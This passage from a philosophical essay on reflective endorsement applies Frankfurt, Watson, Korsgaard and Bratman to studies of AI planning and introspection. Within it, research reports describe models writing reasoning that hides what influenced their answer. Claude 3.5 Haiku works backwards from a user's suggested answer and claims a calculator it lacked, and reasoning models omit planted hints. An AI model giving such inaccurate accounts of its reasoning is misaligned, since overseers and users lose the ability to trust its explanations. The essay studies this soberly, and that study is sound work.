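The footnote suggests that being able to scrutinise one's motives is enough. Even on this reading, Korsgaard's theory demands more than Frankfurt's, because an endorsement has to rest on a principle and can't be a mere preference.

### Judging what is worth doing

In "Free Agency", a 1975 essay reprinted in the same collection, Watson proposes to replace the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the opponent's face with a racquet. Neither of them gives the act any value, even one outweighed by the value of holding back.

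Watson explains what valuing adds with a model from decision theory. In symbols, the expected desirability of an action a is

D(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) V(s)

where P(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state of affairs s, and V(s) is the value of that state. On a view that Watson associates with Hume, reason works out the probabilities and the sum, while the values come from elsewhere. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also decides what has value and how much. An agent could apply the formula perfectly, and so compare its options very well, without ever evaluating its ends.

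A person's valuational system, in Watson's terms, is whatever leads them to judge that an action is the thing to do, all things considered. Their motivational system is whatever moves them to act. The two largely overlap, because a supposed value that never inclined someone to act would not be their value. When someone is moved to act against their judgment of what to do, as a kleptomaniac is, the action is unfree.

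For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that they would articulate in a cool and honest moment as defining a good life, though it isn't obvious that this has to involve words. Not every deep-seated attitude is a value in this sense. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked, for example, may recoil from it while seeing no justification for staying married.

Frankfurt's agent takes a stance on a desire, whereas Watson's usually asks which course of action is most worth pursuing. If Watson's agent judges that it is keeping a promise, the reasons for keeping it are also reasons to want to be moved by the desire to keep it. The agent may then form a second-order volition, but its importance comes from the judgement about the action.

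The collection also includes Charles Taylor's "Responsibility for Self", which sets a higher standard for evaluation. Taylor points out that even a dog "evaluates" a beefsteak positively. A person who puts off lunch to swim first has compared two desires, but only to fit both in. Strong evaluation, as Taylor calls it, means judging the desires themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, which Frankfurt's theory does not require. For example, someone might refuse to run away because it would be cowardly, rather than because staying would bring more pleasure.

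In his lectures, Frankfurt argues against relying on value judgements. People reasonably ignore many activities they recognise as valuable because those activities don't fit into their lives. A person could not work out what to care about even from a complete and accurate list of what is valuable. This is a good objection to any theory that identifies a person's values with their beliefs about what is good. It is a weaker objection to Watson's theory, because on his view a value must also move the person to some degree.

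### Commitments that last

So far the theories describe an agent at a single moment. In Frankfurt's example, a person may be willing to act on an idle desire to flick away a crumb, but would not care if the desire disappeared. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and try to revive the desire if it begins to fade. Caring therefore connects a person's desires at one time with their later desires.

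Michael Bratman makes this connection over time central. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he describes a plan as settling a question about the future before the time comes to act. The plan raises further questions about means and rules out some of the answers. Someone who has decided to visit a friend in another city on Saturday has to work out how to get there, and can turn down lunch at home that day without weighing it against the trip. Millgram explains in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* that plans usually start out sketchy and that a person needs a special reason to abandon one. Bratman's norms require plans to be consistent, include the necessary means, and be reasonably stable.

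Bratman's notion of a plan is stronger than the causal definitions that researchers apply to networks. For him, a plan is a commitment, and part of its purpose is to save deliberation later. But having a plan doesn't require reflecting on one's motives. Frankfurt's wanton addict could plan to buy drugs on Friday and keep to that plan all week. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) lists reflecting on motives and forming plans as separate features of human agency.

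Bratman explains reflective endorsement in terms of policies about how much weight to give different considerations in deliberation. A manager might have a policy of ignoring personal dislikes when deciding whom to promote. The policy is a stance on one of the manager's own motives, but the manager can adopt it once and apply it for years with little further reflection.

### What stops the questions

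If a desire is mine only because I want it to move me, something must also make that second-order desire mine. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered in 1971 that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on their work doesn't need to ask whether they want to want this.

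Watson replies that it is arbitrary to refuse to consider desires of a still higher order. If the decisive commitment is what matters, then it serves the purpose that the higher-order desire was meant to serve. A person could also commit directly to a course of action, which would make the hierarchy unnecessary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that the account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

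Watson's other objection would apply even if the regress stopped. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict, and it is unclear why it should have any special authority. Suppose the unwilling addict's wish to abstain is left over from a strict upbringing, and he feels no more attached to it than to the craving. It would then be odd to say that he really sides with abstinence just because the wish is about the craving.

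In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt describes a person as wholehearted when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them, and no higher-order desire conflicts with it. This stops the regress better, because an absence of conflict is not a further desire that needs endorsing. It does less to answer the question of authority, since a person may feel no conflict because they have never thought about the matter or have been indoctrinated.

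Watson's introduction to the collection raises this last possibility with the citizens of *Brave New World*, who might well have the wills they want. He admits that his own theory has the same problem. Frankfurt accepts the consequence. He says that a person's present effort to define and manage themselves makes a motive their own, whatever its history. He also thinks that justification has to end in facts about what a person already cares about. Parents' love for their children gives them reasons, and that love doesn't usually depend on having found the children exceptionally valuable.

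On Watson's view, the regress doesn't arise in the same form. A person can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others, so someone who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left. This explains why a person's values as a whole can't be alien to them, but not why any particular value deserves its place. A theory of this kind may not be able to explain more than that.

Korsgaard shows how hard it can be to find a point where reflection can stop. In her example, a lawyer discovers a late will that leaves a dead client's money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer could easily suppress it, though she would disapprove of herself for doing so. But she accepts Hume's theory, so she believes that she disapproves of injustice only because it usually does harm, and that it would do none here. She therefore sets her disapproval aside and is inclined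 to do what is most useful. She can then ask why usefulness is a reason either, and Hume's theory gives no point at which she should stop asking.

Korsgaard argues that a person has to act on some principle and takes it from their practical identity, and that violating an identity that matters deeply to them means no longer being someone whose life they find worth living. To explain why reflection has authority, she borrows the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler's distinction between power and authority. People often fail to do what they have concluded they should, so reflection does not always have power over them. But they then punish themselves with guilt and regret, which shows that they accept reflection's right to govern them.

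The distinction usefully separates a motive's authority from its strength. The appeal to guilt is less convincing, because guilt can persist after reflection has rejected it. By Korsgaard's own account, the lawyer might destroy the will and hate herself for it while still believing that the feeling was unfounded. Guilt therefore can't by itself show which side has authority. Practical identities are open to question too. Korsgaard accepts that further reflection on an identity requires further endorsement of it, so she needs one that a person can't coherently give up. She looks for it in our shared identity as human beings.

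Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything when it could simply watch what the unreflective self believes and does. Korsgaard's lectures suggest that it must decide because someone who has stepped back from an impulse can't proceed without a reason. This seems right for an agent that has to act and is still reflecting, but it doesn't rule out an agent that accurately observes its own motives and lets the strongest determine what it does. Korsgaard says that choice may look like this from the outside, but that to the person deliberating, it is as if something over and above the desires were choosing between them. Her condition is therefore hard to test by observation.

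Bratman gives a more concrete reply to the charge that a higher-order attitude is just another desire. A policy about what counts as a reason organises a person's thought and action over many years, and this continuity is part of what makes someone the same person over time. A passing second-order desire has no such role. The policy therefore differs from the desire in what it does rather than in its order. But a policy can also persist out of habit, and once someone has reopened a question, it would be strange to treat having decided it earlier as a reason in itself. *Rational Planning Agency* defends only a "modest plan conservatism".

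### The conditions, theory by theory

The table separates five things that an agent might have to do, and marks which of them each theory requires.

| Condition | Frankfurt | Korsgaard | Watson | Bratman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing outcomes | Yes, as objects of desire | Yes, as the purpose in a maxim | Yes, as states of affairs to rank | Yes, as what a plan aims at |
| Comparing options | No | No, since she can test one impulse by itself | Yes | Only among options that fit existing plans |
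| Evaluating the end itself | No, a preference is enough | Yes, together with the act | Yes | Not in order to plan |
| Taking a stance on one's own motive | Yes | Yes | No, though one may follow from a judgement about what to do | Not in order to plan, but yes for policies about reasons |
| Acting because of that stance | Yes for a free will, but not for being a person | Yes for acting as reflection directs, though people can fail | The action has to follow from the agent's values | Yes, where such a policy applies |

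Frankfurt's unwilling addict opposes his craving but acts on it anyway, so his will is unfree, though he is still a person. The willing addict endorses his craving, but he would take the drug even if he stopped endorsing it. Frankfurt treats the willing addict's action as having two sufficient causes, the addiction and the endorsement. An endorsement can therefore count as a cause of an action even when removing it would not change what the agent does.

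## Whether reflection can happen without words

Most theories of endorsement require an agent, at least sometimes, to take a stance on its own motives. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that only creatures with a language can do this (*The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, 2007). On his view, a desire about a desire is a kind of thought about a thought, and a creature can think about a thought only if that thought takes the form of a sentence. If he is right, Frankfurt's second-order volitions require language, and a chess network that never uses words could not have them.

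### The argument that reflection needs sentences

Bermúdez's main example is checking one's own reasoning. Someone who asks whether the evidence supports a belief has to keep both in mind and consider how they are related. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out the most detailed version of the argument, which dates from 2018. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. In the cases at issue, a person consciously takes one thought as the object of another.
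2. The person must therefore be conscious of whatever represents the first thought.
3. This must be something like language or something like an image.
4. It must reveal how the parts of the thought fit together.
5. Images do not reveal this, but sentences do.
6. The sentences must belong either to a natural language, such as English, or to a "language of thought", an inner code in which some philosophers believe thinking takes place.
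7. Nobody is conscious of sentences in the language of thought.
8. So people can think about their thoughts only by way of natural-language sentences.

Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, illustrates the point about structure with the thought that a church is to the left of a Chinese restaurant. Anyone who can think this must also be able to think other things about the church and to think of other objects as being to the left of one another. A sentence has separate words for these abilities, while a picture only shows how the scene looks. Bermúdez thinks maps have a similar problem, because a person has to treat each map as a statement before asking whether one map's information follows from another's.

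Bermúdez accepts that people can reflect on thoughts they have written down or spoken, as well as those they put into words silently, so a model's chain of thought would seem to be the right kind of vehicle for reflection.

### Whether sentences are the only candidates

The argument works by elimination, so it fails if the list of candidates is incomplete. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, points out that Bermúdez admits he has little idea what carries the thoughts of creatures without language. Nobody can rule out a carrier they know so little about. Butterfill adds that arguing by elimination doesn't explain why thinking about a thought should depend on the sentences people use to communicate.

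The list leaves out neural network activations, for example, which are neither sentences nor pictures but can have separable parts. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for "Texas" with those for "California", the model still gave a capital, so it could combine "capital" with either state. Haiku learned from text, so language may be necessary to acquire this kind of structure, even though the activations themselves are not sentences.

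Lurz (2007), in *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, suspects that Bermúdez confuses what carries a thought with what a person uses to keep it in mind. Someone might use an image to keep a thought in mind while an unconscious code carries the thought itself. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente make a related objection in *'What the…!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought*. Inner speech often consists of fragments such as "the meeting!", which need as much interpretation as a map does. Images can also work as well as fragments, as when a chairperson points at a watch instead of telling a speaker "no time". If people can reflect with the help of fragments, they might also be able to reflect with the help of images.

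Bernués and Jorba turn this into a dilemma. If unconscious processes determine what a fragment means, "supermarket!" should work as well as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes", and it is unclear why reflection needs full sentences, or any words at all. If the wording itself has to show the thought's structure, formal logic would do this better than English, but hardly anyone reflects in formal logic.

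Bermúdez replies that natural language displays structure well enough. Medieval logicians could explain in Latin the difference between a single donkey that every farmer beats and a separate donkey for each farmer. Bermúdez also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that unconscious processes settle what inner speech means. He suggests that they do so before the person experiences the words. On this view, the words make the thought available for reflection but don't determine its content.

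This is a good defence of natural language, but it weakens the argument. If the thought has a definite content before the words appear, the words add only conscious access. The argument then depends on assuming that reflection has to be conscious, and gives no reason to think that unconscious reflection would need sentences.

Bermúdez more or less accepts this limit, saying that unconscious thinking about thoughts may or may not exist but is a different subject. In a review of the book, the philosopher Peter Carruthers grants that a certain kind of conscious reflection may involve language, but objects to extending the claim to all thinking about thoughts. He cites people with aphasia who had lost their language but could still think about thoughts. These people had language earlier in life, so their cases don't show that such thinking can develop without it.

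Bermúdez's argument therefore can't rule out unconscious reflection in a network. A theory of endorsement could still require reflection to be conscious, but Frankfurt's doesn't clearly require this. He allows that people can have unconscious desires and can respond to their own motives without noticing.

### Experiments on inner speech

Bernués and Jorba also argue that experiments count against Bermúdez. In one, children aged 4 to 6 learned to pick out toys called "blickets" and said how sure they were. They became less sure when someone introduced as an expert disagreed. In another, children aged 2½ to 4½ answered memory questions, then showed how sure they felt by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character. Psychologists usually think inner speech begins at six or seven, so these children were probably not using it. But they could all understand language, and some may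 have talked to themselves aloud. The results are evidence that reflection can happen without inner speech, but not that it can happen without language.

Other researchers block inner speech in adults by making them talk during a task. In a 1981 experiment by Evans and Brooks, people repeated a counting sequence while judging whether conclusions followed logically. They did no worse than people who stayed silent, and they answered faster. However, the arguments were in sentences, so the participants already had the relevant thoughts in words, which is all Bermúdez requires.

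A study with silent cartoons avoids this problem. Participants watched the cartoons while repeating words they heard through headphones, then chose the most plausible ending. The choice tested whether they could work out what a character believed. Repeating the words made them worse at the task in general but did not affect their ability to attribute beliefs. This is better evidence against Bermúdez, though it concerns other people's beliefs and not the participants' own motives.

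Some people report having no inner speech, a condition called anendophasia. They do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but researchers have found few other differences. They can still speak and write, and no study has tested whether they use speech or writing in place of inner speech when they reflect.

Bermúdez suspects that many of these tasks require only a more primitive ability. For example, an animal might track what another animal can see without attributing beliefs to it. That may be true of some experiments. But Bermúdez needs to distinguish the primitive ability from real reflection by something other than whether language is involved. Otherwise any success without words could be reclassified as primitive, and no experiment could count against the view.

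### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Other philosophers argue that explicit deliberation can't be the basis of intelligent action. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) compares people who use a concept well but can't state its rules to people who know their way around their parish but couldn't draw a map of it.

Ryle argues that some acts are intelligent even though the person did not first deliberate about how to do them. Deliberating is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act required prior deliberation, intelligent deliberation would require it too. A person would then have to deliberate about how to deliberate, and so on without end, and could never begin.

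Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made a similar argument about reasons in 2012. Deliberation is a voluntary activity, so people do it for reasons. If people could act for reasons only by deliberating first, each deliberation would require an earlier one, without end. They think the same problem arises if the deliberation only has to be possible. They conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary, and that people use deliberation to make these processes work better in difficult cases.

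Peter Railton reached a related conclusion in 2009 by considering skilled action. Even someone who deliberates carefully relies on practised abilities, such as noticing which facts are relevant, without deliberating about how to use those abilities.

The regress shows that some actions for reasons don't depend on deliberation, but not how many. Arpaly and Schroeder's view that such actions are everywhere needs further support, though everyday skills such as conversation provide some. It is also unclear what it means to respond to a reason without judging it to be one. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* allows for this possibility, but argues that it requires a controversial account on which reasons reduce to something more basic.

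None of this shows that anyone can reflect without words. Ryle's argument would apply equally to people who could reflect only by talking aloud. It does suggest that reflection in words depends on steps that aren't in words, such as recognising that a fact is relevant. But a step can respond to reasons without being an act of reflection, just as a driver who brakes for a child acts for a good reason without examining any motive.

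Carruthers's description of basic practical reasoning helps to explain why:

desire(P) + belief(Q → P) ⇒ intention(Q)

A person can want P, believe that doing Q will bring it about, and so intend to do Q. For example, a thirsty person who remembers that there is beer in the fridge walks over to get it. The person thinks about the beer and where it is, but doesn't need to think about the desire for it. Reflecting on that desire would take a further thought, such as whether being thirsty is a good enough reason to have a beer.

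### Rats that pause before choosing

Rats can't talk, but they sometimes pause at a fork in a maze and turn their heads back and forth before choosing a path. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, rodents do it when a choice is hard, for example when the maze is new, two outcomes are almost equally good, or the rewards have changed. They stop doing it once a simple rule, such as always turning left at a certain cue, is enough.

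The neuroscientists Johnson and Redish recorded activity in the hippocampus during these pauses. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which usually fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes how the researchers trained rats on a maze with a series of choices, one of which carried an especially large penalty for a mistake. When the rats reached that choice, cells for other parts of the maze also fired in a coordinated way. The researchers worked out which location the cells represented from their combined activity. This location moved ahead of the rat, along the paths it could take.

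Like a probe on a neural network, this method shows that the information is present, but not that the rat uses it to choose. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, provide some causal evidence. They damaged the hippocampus in some rats, which then chose less accurately in a task where the reward kept moving. Rats with an intact hippocampus paused more before they had found the new location than afterwards. But the damage probably also affects a rat's memory of the maze, so the experiment can't show that the rats chose badly because they could no longer look ahead.

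The timing of the activity fits the idea that it helps rats decide. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) describes how it appears early in learning and disappears soon afterwards, as the rat's choices become habitual. *Corrigendum* (Hasz and Redish, 2018), a correction to an earlier paper, reports a similar pattern in a task with two successive choices. Rats paused less at the first choice as they repeated it, and paused more at the second only after something unexpected had happened.

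There are some signs that the rats judge whether a path is worth taking, which requires more than representing it. Researchers associate the pauses with the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, as well as with the hippocampus. Rats and mice also take longer to decide on offers that are barely worth accepting. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people moving through a virtual environment also pause longer, and turn further, when they face such offers.

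These delays suggest the decision is sensitive to how good the options are. They don't prove that the animal compares two values, because a close choice could also take longer if each option suppressed the other, as competing routes do in the Sokoban agent. In the study of virtual navigation, people also hesitated more when they acted against their preferences, such as by turning down a good offer. This hesitation could be a sign of conflict between motives, but such a conflict can slow people down even if they take no stance on it.

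At most, then, the rats deliberate about where to go. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a rat considers whether its hunger should determine where it goes. Bermúdez could accept all the findings, since the book allows that animals can make real decisions if they are sensitive to the consequences of their actions. The experiments are good evidence that rats can look ahead without words and weaker evidence that they can compare options without words, but they don't test whether an animal can reflect on its motives.

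### Written reasoning without reflection

Writing out reasoning doesn't guarantee reflection either. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user also said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its working, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

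The attribution graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer and the multiplication by 5 that would follow. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5, then presented the result as a step towards the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently wrote working that led to the new one.

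Haiku did not always adopt the user's suggested answer. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. When it had to find the difficult cosine and the user suggested no answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and it seems to have guessed.

In the hinted case, the model planned backwards, much as it did when it wrote "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit". That makes sense for a poem, but in a calculation it means the working can't reveal a mistake in the answer. However, the experiment used an artificial problem, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, and their method can't explain why the model took the user's answer into account.

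*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning but still reaches the right answer through computation that it doesn't write down. These cases don't show that the model revised its reasoning without words, because in maths problems it may have memorised the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints towards a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint's influence in 30.3% of these cases.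 A second classification method gave an omission rate of about 17%.

The omission rate ranged from about 10% to 60% across models and also varied by hint. The models failed to acknowledge the hint 64.5% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer, 46.1% when it was attributed to a professor, and 20.6% when it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key.

These rates may understate how often models omit subtler influences. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in an earlier study that used less explicit ones, though the two studies also judged the reasoning differently. The rates may also include cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer by coincidence and so had no influence to report. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases without planted hints in which a model's written reasoning left out important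 parts of its decision.

A model's final answer can leave out information that appears in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by hints. For 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't.

A model can acknowledge a hint without reflecting on it. For example, it could write that the answer must be B because a professor said so, without considering whether the professor's opinion is a good reason. Young's measure would count this as an acknowledgement, but Korsgaard would not count it as reflection, because she requires the agent to ask whether what moves it is really a reason.

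## How far internal planning meets the conditions

The rhyme, chess and Sokoban networks clearly meet only one of the conditions that endorsement theories set, because they represent an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The assessments in the table are based on what researchers have found inside each network so far.

| Condition | Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet | Leela's policy network | The Sokoban agent |
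|---|---|---|---|
| Representing outcomes | Yes, the word that will end the line | Yes, moves later in the game | Yes, routes for itself and the boxes |
| Comparing options | Two candidate words, but no known comparison | Two lines of play, which it seems to process mostly separately | Two routes compete, but no known part of the network rates them |
| Evaluating the end itself | No sign | No sign | No sign |
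| Taking a stance on its own motive and acting because of it | Not tested | Not tested, and the task gives no reason to expect it | Not tested, and the task gives no reason to expect it |

### Means and ends

An agent can represent an outcome without wanting it. One sign of wanting is that the agent finds another way to the outcome when the first is blocked. The Sokoban agent shows this best, since it replaces a route that runs into a wall. Haiku wrote a different line when researchers gave it a different target word. Leela's network starts over on every move, so it can't persist in pursuing an outcome.

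*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) turns philosophical accounts of intention into a formal definition. The definition assumes that a system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and the paper says it is unclear how far language models do this. The Sokoban agent is a doubtful case too, because it fails on long routes. *Desire homuncularism*, a philosophical essay, tries to explain why people deny that the Go program AlphaGo truly cares about winning. AlphaGo's model of the game is complex, but its goal is "thin", like a thermostat's, and the essay suggests the same may be true of language models.

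Any comparing these networks do is between means to an end. A route matters because it gets a box to a target, and a knight sacrifice matters because it wins. In Watson's formula for the desirability of an action, training or the user's request has already supplied the values, and the network works out what would achieve them. In the "green" experiment, Haiku wrote a sensible line leading to a word that didn't rhyme, which suggests that it doesn't reliably check whether a means serves its end.

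The inputs to Leela and the Sokoban agent cannot express a reason against winning or against moving boxes, so these networks could hardly weigh one. A language model can at least read such a reason. Gemma 3 27B's ratings of tasks reversed when a prompt gave it an evil persona, so a prompt can change what a language model treats as good. But nothing suggests that the model assessed the new standard before applying it.

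### Can a model report its own states?

To take a stance on a motive, an agent has to represent the motive as its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can do something like this with their activations. Lindsey, who also led the work on Haiku's couplet, sets four criteria for a model's description of one of its states:

- It is accurate.
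- It would change if the state changed.
- The model doesn't infer it from text it has already written.
- It comes from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and not just from an impulse to write "love".

Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence on the last of these, which is the one that matters most for endorsement.

In one experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Each injection added a steering vector for one of 50 random words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought.

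Another experiment, in which Lindsey did not mention injection to the model, comes closer to the idea of owning an action. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in a random word as its reply before it could answer, a technique called prefilling. In one case the word was "bread". When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, Opus 4.1 normally replied that it was an accident.

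Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. This time the model accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The reason was bizarre, and the model then backed away from it. In another example, the model invented a more plausible reason and stood by it.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept made the model disown the prefilled word less often. Three further results help to interpret this:

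- Lindsey also injected the concept for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on a match and not just on any disturbance.
- Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. If the vector simply made the model more favourable to "bread", it should have worked there too.
- The best layer was slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through, was ineffective here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

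Lindsey concludes that the model checks the word against what it had earlier been disposed to say. The timing result is good evidence that it consults something stored before the reply, but what is stored may not be an intention. Lindsey added the vector at the tokens of the sentence, where it might have meant something like "this sentence has to do with bread". The model could then accept "bread" by working out that it was a likely response, without any record of having planned to say it. Lindsey allows for possibilities between these two. The acceptances also include some replies in which the model first claimed the word and later backed away, because the scoring didn't count these as disowning it.

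Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) followed this up in *From Simulation to Enaction*, using Llama 3.1 70B and activations from ordinary prompts. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer with "Haggis is". When asked, the model usually reported that someone had prefilled the answer. They then replaced what the model had stored for the user's message with what it stores for "Describe haggis". In tests on five topics, this lowered the probability the model gave to the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

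They also did the reverse. When the model had chosen a topic freely, swapping in the stored information for a different topic could make it disown its answer. This worked for all eight topics they tried. The swap had an effect even after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored information only when it has to report on the answer.

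In this experiment, the model may be checking its answer against the question rather than against a plan. The stored information for the user's message includes the request as well as any intention the model formed in response. After the swap, that information in effect contains a request to describe haggis, and an answer to that request could well start with "Haggis is".

### Replications and objections

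Other researchers have mostly tested the injected thoughts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large open models with 821 concepts. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual but not what it was. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

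The result is fragile. In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, Qwen's output also included a claim that it felt as though it had hands. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the same models.

*Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation, based on 14 open models. Injection tends to make a model less confident in whatever it would otherwise have answered, including on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Lindsey had checked that injection didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but a check on answers can miss a change in confidence. Suppose the log odds of "yes" are −20 for the flat Earth and −6 for an injected thought, and injection shrinks both to a quarter:

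flat Earth: −20 → −5, so P(yes) ≈ 0.7%

injected thought: −6 → −1.5, so P(yes) rises from about 0.2% to 18%

The model would then report injected thoughts fairly often, almost never raise a false alarm, and still deny that the Earth is flat. These numbers are invented. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a general bias towards "yes" in small models, but notes that Claude Opus 4 is much larger and may not share it. The objection is also weaker against the prefill experiment, where the effect depends on which concept Lindsey injects and when.

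Some of the detection seems to come from a specific mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that favour answering "no". The base model couldn't tell injected trials from controls. In a different model with public training checkpoints, the ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse responses.

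A mechanism that detects disturbances still might not represent the model's states as its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this distinction to the one between ordinary and reflective computer programs. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The researchers added trials that left the model's activations unchanged and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3 32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. These results fit a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

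The same doubt applies to the prefill experiment. Lindsey suggests that an attention head might do the checking by comparing the word in the text with the word the model had been about to produce. Such a head wouldn't need to represent either word as something the model intended.

A state that influences a model's behaviour also doesn't necessarily show up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain, which changed a model's behaviour and remained readable where its answer formed. The model could learn to name the state without error, but it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a report is accurate but depends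 on something merely correlated with the state. It found that ordinary training on correct reports produces this failure, and that training on deliberately altered states reduces it.

### Recognising an intention and endorsing it

On the most generous reading, Opus 4.1 recognises what it had intended to say, but recognising an intention is not the same as endorsing it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows that the craving is his and wants to resist it. Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to write "bread", and a person can answer yes to that kind of question while regretting the intention.

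On Frankfurt's view, a motive can become a person's own whatever its history, so the fact that the researcher injected the concept doesn't by itself rule out that it became the model's own. But there is no sign that the model took a position on being moved by the concept. It gave a reason only afterward, and Korsgaard's test is whether the agent treats the motive as a good reason to act.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, show that disowning text and acting against it do not always occur together. They used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those it answered the same way across all seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's side of the conversation, and measured whether the model disowned the text when asked and whether it returned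 to its usual answer.

In 32% to 40% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either disowned the inserted text or returned to its usual preference, but not both. It disowned the text but still followed it in 28% of trials where the text was the start of an answer. It returned to its usual preference without disowning the text in 28% of trials where the text was a complete earlier reply. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual one.

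Going back to a usual preference is closer to standing by one's values than recognising one's own text is. But it could just mean that the model acted on its stronger preference, as a wanton would.

Endorsement should also give an agent some influence over its own motives. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found the same effect in models with a billion parameters or fewer, with no trend across model sizes, and suggests that attention may simply mark the word as important. Even if the control were more sophisticated, the models would be following the user's instruction about what to represent, with no view of their own about it.

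### Whose move is the overridden sacrifice?

Leela's network often ranks a winning sacrifice first in a late layer and then plays a safer move. Sandmann and colleagues found this in several Leela networks, though they ran their causal tests on only one. Someone might interpret this as the network wanting the sacrifice but being held back by caution, as a craving gets in the way of an addict's wish to abstain.

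Frankfurt's theory doesn't support this. He uses "will" for the desire that moves an agent to act, so if the network has a will, the safe move expresses it. Nothing suggests that the network has a preference about which tendency wins, so the wanton addict is the better comparison.

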